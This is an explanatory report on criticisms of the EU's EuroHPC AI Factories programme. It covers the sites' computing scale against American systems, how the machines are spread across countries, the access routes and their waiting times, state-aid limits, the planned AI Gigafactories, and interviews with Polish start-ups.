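# Criticisms of the EuroHPC AI Factories: scale, fragmentation, access and use

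## What the AI Factories are and who can use them

The AI Factories are 19 sites in 16 European countries that give researchers, start-ups and small firms free computing time on public supercomputers, along with data, training and technical help, so that they can develop artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union launched the programme in 2024 and runs it through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with its participating states. Critics say the machines are small and scattered over too many countries, getting access takes too long, and Europe has too few AI firms to use them fully.

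### Supercomputers, GPUs and EuroHPC JU

A supercomputer consists of thousands of connected processors that work on a problem in parallel, as the Council of the EU's *Boosting AI with supercomputers* explains. Scientists have long used such machines for simulations, such as those of the climate or new materials. AI relies more heavily on graphics processing units (GPUs). Training a model, which means building it from data, consists mainly of repeating the same multiplications and additions over enormous tables of numbers, and most of these calculations do not depend on one another. A GPU can do thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor handles varied instructions well but relatively few at a time. Large models do not fit into one GPU's memory, so they need several GPUs connected by very fast links. Inference, which means running the finished model for its users, mostly happens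 on GPUs too.

A public supercomputer can therefore be powerful and still be of limited use for AI. Discoverer, in Sofia, Bulgaria, has 1,128 servers in its main partition but only 32 recent Nvidia GPUs, according to EuroHPC JU's machine list. In June 2025, three AI Factory machines were in the top ten of the TOP500, the best-known world ranking of supercomputers. The think tank Interface cautions in *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025) that the ranking does not necessarily reflect how well a machine handles AI.

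EuroHPC JU was set up in 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sits on its board with 38 participating states and three private members. EuroHPC JU buys supercomputers, funds research on European chips and software, and allocates part of the machines' computing time. According to its *AI Factories Update* from January 2026, it had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects since its machines opened to users in December 2021. A node-hour is one server reserved for one hour, and a server may have several GPUs or none.

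### From the proposal to 19 sites

In January 2024 the Commission proposed adding AI Factories to EuroHPC JU's legal mandate, which until then had centred on scientific computing. The Council, where member state governments vote on EU law, adopted the change in June 2024, and a call for host sites followed that September. *EU Boosts European AI Developers with the AI Factories Call for Proposals* reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen presented the call as the next step after opening the existing supercomputers to AI start-ups earlier that year.

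EuroHPC JU chose the sites in three rounds. In December 2024 it picked seven: Barcelona, Bologna, Stuttgart, Athens, Kajaani in Finland, Linköping in Sweden and Bissen in Luxembourg. EUbusiness reported that five of these would get new supercomputers and Barcelona would upgrade its existing one. Athens was already due to get a supercomputer. In March 2025 EuroHPC JU added six more sites, one in Jülich in Germany, which has Europe's fastest computer, and one each in France, Austria, Bulgaria, Poland and Slovenia. It chose the last six in October 2025, one each in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania, and a second each for Spain and Poland.

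An AI Factory is the selected site or group of institutions, not the computer itself. For example, the AI Factory in Kajaani, in northern Finland, belongs to a consortium of six countries, and members such as Denmark and Estonia have a stake in its computer.

EuroHPC JU selected 13 AI Factory Antennas in October 2025 for countries without an AI Factory of their own. An Antenna is a national support office that gives its users remote access to an AI Factory's supercomputer in another country. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*, Britain's Antenna is linked to the AI Factory in Stuttgart, and the Antennas in Cyprus and Malta are linked to the one in Athens. The stated purpose is to widen the network without paying for another supercomputer for each Antenna.

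### What the programme costs and who pays

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives €2.6 billion as the amount "mobilised" for the AI Factories and Antennas, which presumably includes national as well as EU money. Writers often use a figure of €10 billion instead. Interface, for example, refers to 10 billion euros "already invested in AI factories". EuroHPC JU uses that figure for all investment in supercomputing infrastructure and AI Factories between 2021 and 2027, including machines ordered mainly for science. Measuring the programme's results against €10 billion therefore overstates its cost almost fourfold.

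The EU contributes €4.1 billion to EuroHPC JU from three of its spending programmes, adding up the figures in EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). National contributions match that amount, and the two together make up most of the larger sum.

The EU may pay up to half of the purchase price and running costs of an AI Factory's supercomputer, and the host state and its partners pay the rest. An even split is usual for the new AI machines, whatever their size. For smaller general-purpose machines and upgrades, EuroHPC JU covers only 35% of the running costs. The new AI machines vary widely in size and cost. EuroHPC JU (2026) put the contract for LUMI-AI, in Kajaani, Finland, at €387.8 million. Luxembourg's machine costs €80 million and will have 1,008 GPUs, while Stuttgart's has a budget of €55 million, about a seventh of the LUMI-AI contract.

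The split also determines who allocates the computing time. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the two sides allocate access at Stuttgart in proportion to their investments, and the same applies at Kajaani. EuroHPC JU's access rules therefore cover about half of such a machine, and the national side allocates the rest.

### Which machines exist

In January 2026 EuroHPC JU grouped the 19 sites by what they could offer users. It listed three under existing systems, although none of these was in production yet. Jülich's JUPITER was about to enter production, the Greek machine, Daedalus, was being installed, and the French one, Alice Recoque, was still being procured. Six sites were offering older machines until new ones arrived: Barcelona, Bologna, Kajaani, Luxembourg, and the Bulgarian and Slovenian sites. The remaining ten were waiting for new systems.

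Since then the first three have made the most progress. JUPITER, which has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips, is running, and it ranked fifth in the world in November 2026. EuroHPC JU and its Greek partner inaugurated Daedalus on 19 October 2026. Alice Recoque should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

The other 16 sites depend on 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, in Barcelona. In early December 2026, EuroHPC JU listed eleven running systems, none of which was one of the 15 new machines. Stuttgart's may be close to running, since EuroHPC JU expected it to start in the second half of 2026.

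By the end of August EuroHPC JU had signed six contracts, all for sites from the first round of selection: Barcelona's upgrade in January, Stuttgart in March, Bologna and Linköping in April, Luxembourg in July and Kajaani in August. Among the sites selected later, Sofia had at least reached the tender stage. EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of Discoverer++* (2026) set a June deadline for bids and a target of installation by the end of the year.

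At Kajaani, for example, at least two and a half years will pass between site selection and the first users. EuroHPC JU selected the site in December 2024, opened the tender in May 2025 and signed the contract on 31 August 2026. CSC, the Finnish computing centre that will house the LUMI-AI supercomputer, expects deployment in the second half of 2027 (*Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer*).

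Some systems that opened in 2026 are easy to mistake for the new AI supercomputers that are still to come. Arrhenius, which EuroHPC JU inaugurated in Linköping in September 2026, is a general-purpose computer with 1,528 Nvidia superchips. It takes AI work but is separate from the machine on order for the Swedish AI Factory. In Bologna, an extension to the older Leonardo computer opened in June, but the new AI supercomputer has not yet opened.

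Sites can serve users while they wait for a new machine. Since April 2025, Stuttgart has offered firms test access to its partners' existing computers, as well as courses and advice. Over the same period, Kajaani has served start-ups on LUMI, the predecessor of the machine now on order.

### How users get computing time

EuroHPC JU runs three "industrial innovation" access routes, which only firms may use. A fourth route, AI for science, is open to universities, research institutes, public authorities and companies. Researchers can also apply through the older routes for scientific computing, of which "regular" and "extreme scale" offer the largest awards. Applicants from some countries outside the EU qualify for at least some machines, and the list of countries in EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* includes Britain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine.

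Users pay nothing for time awarded in this way. In return, they acknowledge the machine in their publications, contribute to events that publicise the results, and write a final report. Several host sites also sell pay-per-use time.

| Route | Meant for | Award | Deadlines | Promised time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Firms new to supercomputers | 5,000 GPU-hours over 1–3 months | None | 2 working days |
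| Fast Lane | Firms with some experience | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours over 1–3 months | None | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Firms with large AI projects | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours over 3–12 months | Two a month | About 10 working days |
| AI for science | Research with AI | Fixed amount over 12 months | Bimonthly | 1 month |
| Regular | Large research projects | 12 months | Two a year | 4 months |
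| Extreme scale | The very largest research projects | 12 months | Two a year | 6 months |

The promises for the two quickest routes match EuroHPC JU's current rules. *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), a EuroHPC JU call that is still open, allows two working days to check eligibility and technical fit, and applicants do not compete with each other. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* provides for approval within four working days.

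The ten-day figure for Large Scale comes from 2025 documents. Interface gives ten days, and EuroHPC JU's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) gives two weeks after the cut-off date. The exact GPU-hour limits also come from the EuroHPC JU document. The current call keeps the 50,000 GPU-hour threshold and the one-year limit. The review times for the three research routes come from EuroHPC JU's March 2026 presentation.

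On routes with deadlines, the review period starts at the deadline, however early the user applies. A research group that has just missed a cut-off for regular access could wait ten months for an answer, six until the next cut-off and four for the review. For extreme scale access, the wait could be a full year. A firm in the same position on the Large Scale route would lose about a month. Researchers who only want to test or develop their code get an answer two weeks after a monthly cut-off. Much of the dispute over access is about how applicants fare in practice.

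The fast access routes for industry also have limited machine time. In June 2025 EuroHPC JU (2025) set aside up to 30% of its overall share for them. If the EU had paid for half of a computer and so held half of its time, that would be up to 15% of the total. Companies may well get a larger share of the new AI machines, since EuroHPC JU describes these as designed primarily for start-ups and small firms.

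A GPU-hour, the unit in the table, is one GPU reserved for one hour. The Fast Lane maximum of 50,000 GPU-hours is enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months, or 68 for one month. That is enough to adapt an existing model to a company's own data, known as fine-tuning, but far too little to train a leading model from scratch. A Playground award is equivalent to about two GPUs running for three months. The Large Scale ceiling of 2.4 million GPU-hours is equivalent to about 274 GPUs running for a year, or a little over 1% of the chips in JUPITER.

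### The AI Gigafactories

The EU also plans AI Gigafactories for work on a much larger scale, which industry will lead and mostly pay for. EuroHPC JU and participating states will buy computing time there instead of owning the machines. The original plan was for each site to have more than 100,000 advanced AI chips. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), published in July, sets the minimum at three to four times the number in the most powerful AI Factory. The call provides for up to seven sites, none of which exists yet. Bids to build the larger ones were due by 3 December 2026, and bids for the others are due by 4 February 2027.

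## The objection that the computing power is small and spread over too many sites

### How the chips compare with American ones

In January 2026 EuroHPC JU counted 30,324 GPUs in its running supercomputers and expected 27,104 more from JUPITER, Daedalus and Arrhenius. All three have since opened, so the total should now be a little over 57,000.

That count overstates what the machines can do for AI, because many of the chips are old. Barcelona has 4,480 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Most of the others in the original 30,324 are Nvidia A100s and AMD MI250Xs, which came out in 2020 and 2021 and are roughly a third as fast as an H100 in AI training. A fairer measure is the H100 equivalent, which adjusts for speed. If each older chip counts as a third of an H100, EuroHPC JU's whole network comes to about 40,000 H100 equivalents. JUPITER alone provides around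 24,000, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the AI Gigafactories.

*EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, puts the first 13 AI Factories at about 57,000 high-end chips and calls that "far too little". The number appears to come from a consultancy's estimate. It is close to EuroHPC JU's own total, but probably by coincidence, since that total also includes machines outside the 13 sites. For comparison, the paper cites Meta, which planned to have the equivalent of nearly 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024. That is about 15 times what EuroHPC JU's network has now, although Meta also needs its chips to run social networks for billions of people.

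The largest American machine is also much bigger than the largest European one. Colossus, built in Memphis by Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000 AI chips according to Interface in October 2025, about eight times as many as JUPITER. Those chips were H100s or newer, so the gap in H100 equivalents was at least as large. The Colossus figure is more than a year old, and American companies have kept building, so JUPITER has presumably fallen further behind.

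Stargate, the data centre project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, is a less useful comparison for the chips now running in Europe, because its headline figures are plans. The companies intend to spend $500 billion and build up to 10 gigawatts of computing capacity across Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and elsewhere.

### Why the largest machine matters for training

To train a large model, engineers divide the data, and usually the model too, among thousands of GPUs. Each GPU uses its share to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The GPUs then combine their results, so that all of them start the next step from the same updated model. They repeat this exchange many thousands of times in one training run, and they have to exchange more data when the model is larger.

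Inside one supercomputer, very fast links carry the results that GPUs exchange during training. Between Bologna and Kajaani, the exchange would take much longer, leaving the GPUs idle. Some companies train across several data centres, using dedicated fibre or methods that exchange results less often. However, EuroHPC JU awards time on particular machines, so the size of the largest machine matters more for one large training run than the total computing power across all sites.

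A run that used 200,000 chips for 30 days would take 144 million GPU-hours. If its chips were equally fast, JUPITER would need about 250 days of exclusive use to complete the same run. No firm could get that much time, because the largest Large Scale award equals about four days of the whole machine.

Total computing power matters more when many users have smaller jobs. Fifty firms that each want to adapt an existing model can work on several machines without any loss. Public machines can also train medium-sized models. Swiss researchers trained a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on a public machine with 10,752 Nvidia superchips, fewer than half as many as JUPITER has. TildeOpen's developers used LUMI and JUPITER for their model, which has more than 30 billion parameters. According to Interface, the large commercial models have hundreds of billions of parameters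 or more.

The European Commission concedes most of this objection. Its *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) says that the most advanced AI Factories would have up to 25,000 advanced chips, enough only for "middle-range AI models", and proposes Gigafactories for larger models.

*The EU's (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025), a CEPS commentary based on the siting study, argues that Europe would find it hard ever to catch up in generative AI and should consider smaller, specialised models and other kinds of AI. JUPITER is not obviously too small for that purpose. The objection about size is strongest against the Commission's own ambition to produce leading models in Europe.

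### The Gigafactories: from five sites to seven

In February 2025 von der Leyen announced that the EU would invest in three to five Gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, or up to 500,000 in total. By June, 76 groups had expressed interest. Interface still expected the EU to choose five sites by the end of 2025. Instead, the Council changed EuroHPC JU's legal mandate in January 2026, and the call for bids for up to seven sites came out in July.

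Reports conflict on the new minimum size for AI gigafactories. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives a minimum of 100,000 chips for every site. *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) gives that minimum for three sites and 75,000 chips for the other four, which matches the tender. Both minimums apply only to the second of two phases and are measured in H100 equivalents.

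| | Each of 4 medium sites | Each of 3 large sites | All 7 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money for phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money for phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |

The planned total for the Gigafactories has risen from 500,000 to 600,000, but the original figure counted actual chips and the new one counts H100 equivalents. EuroHPC JU rates one chip in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system as 4.55 H100 equivalents. A large Gigafactory could therefore meet its minimum with about 22,000 of these chips. That is fewer chips than JUPITER has, but they would provide about four times the computing power. All seven sites together would need about 132,000. If the 500,000 chips in the original plan had been GB300s, they would have equalled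 nearly 2.3 million H100s, almost four times the new minimum.

The comparison is rough, because the Commission never said which chips it had in mind. Bidders may also exceed the minimum and earn more points for doing so, up to 100,000 H100 equivalents at a medium site and 200,000 at a large one. If all seven sites reached those caps, the total would be one million. But anyone who assumes "100,000 chips" means the same thing in 2026 as in early 2025 will overestimate the new plan.

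Much of the money is also uncertain. Only the €1 billion for phase 1 is a firm EU commitment, which participating states must at least match. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* notes that the widely reported €30 billion is an estimate of what the whole scheme could mobilise, including €20 billion from private investors. The firm plan, which excludes the later public money, is for 220,000 H100 equivalents, and a medium site would start at about the size of JUPITER.

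Even the full minimum computing capacity is modest by American standards, equal to what Meta planned to have at the end of 2024. A large site would have half as many H100 equivalents as Colossus had chips in 2025. The seven sites' combined minimum power capacity is 930 megawatts, less than a tenth of Stargate's target.

Public users will share each Gigafactory with commercial customers. If a public project needs an exceptionally large block of chips for one training run, EuroHPC JU requires the operator only to make its best effort to provide it. A consortium may also divide a Gigafactory among several locations, in one or more countries, as long as one location reaches 75,000 H100 equivalents in phase 2. A 100,000-chip Gigafactory could therefore have a quarter of its capacity at other locations.

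Several firms have said they will bid. The German cloud company Polarise (2026) announced in August that it planned to join a consortium. In November, Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton teamed up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Their bid is probably for a medium site, since Agence Europe lists only Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as competing for large ones.

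EuroHPC JU has not selected any gigafactory sites yet, and bidding for the medium ones is still open. It moved the deadline for those bids from November to February because member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. After signing, a consortium has up to 18 months to get phase 1 running. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target, and the delay makes that harder to meet for the medium sites. Until a gigafactory is running, JUPITER or a similar machine is the most the EU can offer.

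### Are the AI Factories in the wrong places?

Critics of the spread argue that the EU has put its machines where supercomputers already were rather than where people develop AI. Kyosovska and Renda tested this on the first 13 sites. They scored each European region on AI publications, AI patents and venture capital invested in AI start-ups, using data mostly from 2021 to mid-2025. They scaled each measure from 0 to 100 and added the three. Inner London came first, followed by the regions around Paris, Munich and Eindhoven, and then Stockholm.

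Only three of the 13 AI Factories are in a top-20 AI region: the French one near Paris, the one in Stuttgart, and JUPITER's in Jülich, which is part of the Cologne region. Nine of the 13 are at sites that already had a EuroHPC supercomputer. Bulgaria, Greece and Slovenia each have an AI Factory but no leading AI region.

The index favours large regions over small ones with a lot of AI activity for their size, because it adds up totals. Its top 20 also includes British and Swiss regions, where the EU could not have put an AI Factory. Being in a top-20 region is weak evidence that a site has contact with local AI firms. Jülich, for example, is a small town well outside Cologne. Interface used the EU's general ranking of regional innovation instead and got a more favourable result, with nine of the same 13 sites in "leading" or "strong" regions. Most AI Factories are therefore in capable regions,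 but few are in the main centres of AI.

Interface also found that universities or research institutes belong to ten or eleven of the 13 consortia that run the sites (it gives both counts), and in Sweden, Greece and Poland they lead the AI Factory entirely. Slightly more than half of the consortia have a partner that is a private company or supports private companies. Only three offer start-ups contact with investors or other funders. Interface concluded that the AI Factories are well placed to serve public research but may struggle to attract commercial users.

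Most sites also lack a clear specialism. Nine of the 13 cover at least five sectors, and only Stuttgart's concentrates entirely on its region's main strength, engineering and manufacturing. This is less of a problem for the hardware, since the same GPU can train a model for farming or for car design, than for the support that is supposed to set an AI Factory apart from an ordinary supercomputer. The nine sites will need much of the same expertise to advise firms in so many sectors, and a small site will find it hard to have an expert in each.

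The complaint about coordination is older than the AI Factories. In a May 2024 special report on the EU's AI ambitions, the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found that the Commission lacked the governance tools and up-to-date information to coordinate AI investment well with member states. The auditors assessed policy from before EuroHPC JU chose the first AI Factories, so their report shows that the problem was already known but not that the AI Factories repeated it.

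### What the replies answer

The usual reply is that users do not need to be near the machine. CEPS accepts this for training and calls it sensible to choose sites for their land, energy and existing equipment. But it disputes the Commission's promise that AI Factories will become lively communities that attract talent, writing that "Talent won't go to the factories". Distance does matter for inference, because users waiting for an answer notice the delay it adds.

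The US builds many of its data centres away from its main centres of AI talent, which supports the reply. The talent is concentrated in places such as Silicon Valley, New York, Seattle and Boston, while Kyosovska and Renda list northern Virginia, Texas, Oregon and Iowa among the main locations for data centres. Microsoft is building a large training site in Wisconsin, and Meta is building one in Louisiana.

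Both points justify putting a machine far from AI researchers, but not building so many machines. American companies also build far from their engineers, but their sites are very large. If location hardly matters to users, the EU could have built a few large machines where power is cheap and clean. Kyosovska and Renda found that only the Swedish AI Factory site, and to some extent the Finnish one, had electricity prices comparable with those in data centre regions in the US and China.

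The Antennas have kept the number of machines down by giving 13 countries and regions remote access instead. But if remote access is good enough for them, it would probably have been good enough for some of the 16 countries with a machine, which weakens the case for having so many.

The better defence of spreading out the sites is political. Kyosovska and Renda acknowledge that a wide spread gives more Europeans a chance to use the machines, and a local centre can help firms in their own language. Host states also pay about half the cost, and a government may be less willing to pay for a computer abroad, though some do, as in the six-country consortium behind Kajaani.

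Concentrating the GPUs at one site would not have done much about size. All of EuroHPC JU's GPUs together would make a machine of about 40,000 H100 equivalents. That would be two-thirds larger than JUPITER, a real gain for anyone training a large model, but only a fifth of the size of Colossus in 2025. The budget limits size more than the number of sites does. EuroHPC JU estimates that one Gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, while the €2.6 billion for all the AI Factories and Antennas would pay for little more than half of one.

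### Does the network work as one system?

Many of the drawbacks of spreading computing power over so many sites would shrink if the sites were federated, with one login and an easy way to move data and jobs between machines. The European Commission promised in 2025 that the Gigafactories would be federated with the AI Factories. CEPS was still calling for a federated network with "seamless remote access" in December 2025.

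So far, the clearest shared elements are EuroHPC JU's common application portal and a website that serves as a single gateway to the AI Factories. These save users from searching 19 separate sites, but they do not amount to a full federation. It remains unclear whether a user can move a job from a full machine to an idle one without starting again. Kyosovska and Renda also found little research cooperation between the regions that host AI Factories. They did not study the computing centres themselves, but their finding suggests that the network cannot rely on much existing collaboration.

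A complete federation would help mainly with smaller jobs. It could send a firm's work to whichever site had free GPUs, but the links between cities would still be too slow for 19 sites to train one large model as a single machine does.

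## The objection that access is slow and bureaucratic

A start-up has to apply before it can use an existing machine, even if its work would fit easily on one. When the European Commission proposed the AI Factories in January 2024, Science|Business' *Commission proposes ‘artificial intelligence factories’* (2024) already listed access and an ethics requirement among the open questions.

### From registration to the first job

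A founder can rent a GPU from a commercial cloud in minutes by opening an account, entering a card number, picking a machine and logging in, though large orders take longer.

Pieter Levels, who runs an AI business, signed up for the AI Factories in October 2025. In the blog post *EU AI factories require proposal calls and endless ethical questionnaires* (2025), he describes confirming an email address and reaching a list of calls for proposals, one of which his business had to fit. The form then asked about "Respect for Human Agency" and about social and environmental well-being, followed by more pages of similar questions. Both phrases match principles in the Commission's ethics guidance for research grant applicants. Levels concluded that the EU had presented the way universities apply for supercomputer time as an AI plan.

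The post ends with the application submitted and no decision yet. It describes one person's experience of the form and gives no information about how long a decision takes or how likely approval is.

Levels may also have filled in the wrong form. The post calls the list "Supercomputer Access Calls", and EuroHPC JU's website lists supercomputers and AI Factories separately. The fast routes for firms had been open since April 2025, but Levels does not name the call he chose. If he ended up on a route for researchers, his experience is weak evidence about the paperwork on the fast routes. The website would still be at fault, since he got there by pressing a button marked "access now".

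On the Playground route, the smallest of the three for firms, a firm picks one supercomputer and fills in what EuroHPC JU calls a brief application. Once EuroHPC JU approves the project, the host site helps the firm set up its work. The firm can use only the machine it applied for, whereas a cloud customer can switch to another type of GPU at any time.

The firm has to complete the paperwork, but it pays nothing for the computing time. If a commercial GPU costs €3 an hour, a Playground award is worth €15,000 and the largest Fast Lane award is worth €150,000. Many small firms would fill in a long form for that amount, but a founder who needs one GPU for an afternoon would not.

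Applicants also need some knowledge to choose an access route, and unlike cloud customers, they have to prepare for an evaluation. The Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations offers to help them choose, and its *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* advertised a webinar on how EuroHPC JU evaluates applications.

Some sites are adding other ways to get access. *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Barcelona's accelerator programme for start-ups left its pilot phase in October 2026, and that firms can now reach some of its services through Nvidia's start-up portal. The AI Factory in Jülich has also partnered with Nvidia's start-up programme. These arrangements should make the services easier to find, but they presumably leave EuroHPC JU's own application unchanged.

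### Why quick approval does not make a supercomputer work like a cloud

Even after its project is approved, a firm usually has to wait to use a GPU. Supercomputer users typically write a script that states how many servers they need and for how long, then submit it to a scheduling program, which queues the job until enough servers are free. *AI Factories: It's time to rethink the Cloud-HPC divide* (Garcia Lopez and colleagues, 2025) says the wait can last from minutes to days. The job then keeps the same servers until it ends, even if it needs fewer of them at times. A cloud divides its hardware into virtual machines, which customers can add or drop as their needs change.

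Supercomputers suit long training runs. Users get direct access to the hardware and to very fast links between servers, without the extra layers of software that slow cloud services somewhat. A queue of a few hours also matters little to a job that will run for a week.

The queue is a serious problem for inference. A firm does not know when its customers will send requests, and customers expect an answer within seconds, so some GPUs must always be ready and more must be available at busy times. The problem is milder for developers who are still experimenting, but waiting to test each small change slows them down. Many centres offer notebooks, web pages where developers run code piece by piece. Garcia Lopez and colleagues call these a façade because they still depend on the same queue.

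AI developers often pack their programs into containers, which hold the code and everything it needs to run, and use a system called Kubernetes to distribute them over many servers. Supercomputers use different software, so a start-up that works this way may have to adapt its code and learn new tools first. A week of setting up would take a quarter of a one-month Playground award.

Garcia Lopez and colleagues describe three ways to build an AI Factory on a supercomputer. A centre can put a simple web page in front of the queue, which leaves most of the problem in place. It can buy separate hardware for cloud use, but then neither system can use the other's idle GPUs. They prefer a third design, in which supercomputer and cloud software run side by side and share the GPUs. They also argue that most European centres lack the money and expertise to become public cloud providers, and should connect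 to outside clouds for services that the public uses directly.

The paper proposes a design but does not test it or measure queues at the AI Factories. One author works at the Barcelona centre, which hosts an AI Factory, and another works at OpenNebula, which makes cloud software of the kind the paper recommends. The difference between a batch queue and a cloud is well established, though, and faster approval does not remove it.

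### What Polish start-ups wanted

Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (July 2026) is based on ten interviews in Poland, each about 45 minutes long. Interface spoke to five start-ups, four industry associations and research bodies, and Cyfronet, the computing centre in Kraków that hosts one of the two Polish AI Factories. Three of the start-ups worked in healthcare and life sciences, one in space and one in defence. Neither AI Factory was running yet.

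| Point raised | Respondents, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Storing and processing data in Europe | 10 |
| Cost of computing as a constraint | 7 |
| Protection of intellectual property | 6 |
| Lack of usable data | 6 |
| Bureaucracy as a possible barrier | 5 |
| Preference for a managed system over a bare machine | 5 |
| Value of local human support | 5 |
| Easy switching between providers | 4 |
| Isolation from other users that would pass an outside audit | 3 |

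One start-up wanted a decision within two to four weeks and access to the machine shortly afterwards. The times EuroHPC JU promises for Playground and Fast Lane are well within that limit. The respondents who named bureaucracy were describing what they expected, because nobody could yet apply for time on the new Polish machines. Their answers show that the AI Factories have a reputation for bureaucracy, but not how the application process works in practice.

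One start-up had bought its own computers, mainly because of cost but also out of concern for its intellectual property, since up to 95% of the company's value lay in data it had collected and labelled. Cyfronet told Interface that it takes no share of what users create, keeps their computing and storage separate, and holds two security certificates. Interface wants such commitments written into standard contracts that a start-up can read before it applies.

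The same start-up also worried about the lack of a service-level agreement, a contract that sets the performance a provider must deliver, and asked for audits by a private security firm. Cyfronet's certificates only partly address these concerns. ISO 27001, for example, covers how an organisation manages security but does not guarantee how often the machine will be available.

Switching is hard even between EuroHPC JU's own machines, because LUMI in Finland has AMD chips, Barcelona's MareNostrum 5 has Nvidia chips, and the two makers' software is incompatible. EuroHPC JU launched a common access platform for its supercomputers in April 2026, but planned to add the AI Factories in later releases. The start-ups also wanted to be able to move to commercial clouds, so they asked for the standard tools and interfaces that those clouds use.

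Interface concluded that demand for public computing is real but concentrated in sectors where firms handle sensitive data, such as health, space and defence. Four of the five start-ups wanted it mainly for training and one mentioned inference. None described large language models as its core work. This is evidence against the idea that only developers of large language models, such as the French firm Mistral, need AI computing.

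The interviews do not fully support the conclusion about sectors, because all five start-ups came from those sectors and Interface had no firms from other sectors to compare them with. The start-ups' demand also did not depend on the provider being public or European. Interface thinks most of them would accept an American cloud that offered the same guarantees on data, ownership and audits. The AI Factories would then have to compete on price and on support, where a local engineer who can give phone support in Polish is a real advantage.

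Ten interviews cannot show what share of European start-ups would use an AI Factory or how many GPU-hours they would need. Half of the respondents were not start-ups, so "five out of ten" does not mean that half of firms see bureaucracy as a barrier. Interface acknowledges that the sample is small and limited to one country, but expects practical requirements such as speed and data protection to apply elsewhere. This seems reasonable, since little about them is specific to Poland.

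### Why half of a machine may be closed to free use by firms

EU state aid law limits how much free computing time the Polish AI Factories can offer from the half of each machine's time that Poland allocates. The law restricts public support to selected companies because it can distort competition. Free GPU-hours can count as state aid, since a start-up that receives them saves money that its competitors have to spend.

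Marek Kasztelnik, who coordinates Cyfronet's AI Factory, told Interface that an EU act exempts the EU-funded half from these rules, so start-ups can already use that half for free. Each country sets its own rules for the national half. Poland had not yet decided how to award its half to firms when Interface published the study.

Kasztelnik expects other host countries to have the same problem, but Interface points out that this is unproven without a comparison of those countries. Austria's national rules also differ from EuroHPC JU's. Eligibility for the national share depends on national funding agencies' criteria, and users apply through a separate Austrian platform, according to Stoehr in *AIF User Journey*. A firm that wants computing time from both the national and EuroHPC JU shares may therefore have to follow two sets of rules.

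The state-aid problem reduces the free computing time available, but it does not slow down an application to EuroHPC JU. If many firms apply, the reduction could lead to longer waits or more rejections. If the national half stays closed, start-ups can use for free only the share that EuroHPC JU reserves for them, which is at most about 15% of a machine under its 2025 policy.

Interface suggests that the Commission and national governments agree on a template for the national half, covering which activities qualify and how to audit them. Without one, start-ups could get much more free computing time in some countries than in others. The AI Gigafactories could have the same problem, because EuroHPC JU's new mandate also promises small firms free access to them and some consortia span several countries.

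### Days or months?

EuroHPC JU replies that firms have their own access routes, with "minimal administrative overhead" (EuroHPC JU, *High-Performance Computing*, 2026). In November 2025, a few weeks after Levels's post, it said that it had made applying faster and simpler and that projects could start within a few days (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

Officials and critics can both be right when they cite waits of days and months respectively, because they may be describing different access routes. The promised times range from two working days for Playground access to six months for extreme scale access. A group that has just missed an AI for science deadline waits about three months in total.

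The date of the complaint also matters, because the fast industrial routes did not exist before April 2025. Firms that applied earlier had to use alternatives, including a call for AI and data-intensive work, with access promised within a month of each deadline. Anyone who still picks a research route by mistake will also wait longer than the officials' figures suggest.

EuroHPC JU's figures are targets. The Playground figure covers the time to get access, but the Fast Lane figure covers only the time to approval. Neither includes the time a firm spends writing the application, moving its data, adapting its software or waiting in the queue. A fair comparison with a cloud service would measure the time from registration to the first finished job.

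Measured waiting times would settle much of this, but neither Levels nor Interface has any, and EuroHPC JU's calls and presentations give only the targets and no approval rates. If EuroHPC JU has published such figures, they are most likely in its activity report for 2025 or its study of users' requirements, both from June 2026. An overall approval rate could mislead because it would combine different selection processes. Playground applicants do not compete with each other, so most eligible projects should succeed, whereas under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) a panel of experts selects the Large Scale projects. The policy also lets firms with certain awards from the European Innovation Council, an EU funder of start-ups, skip the evaluation and go first.

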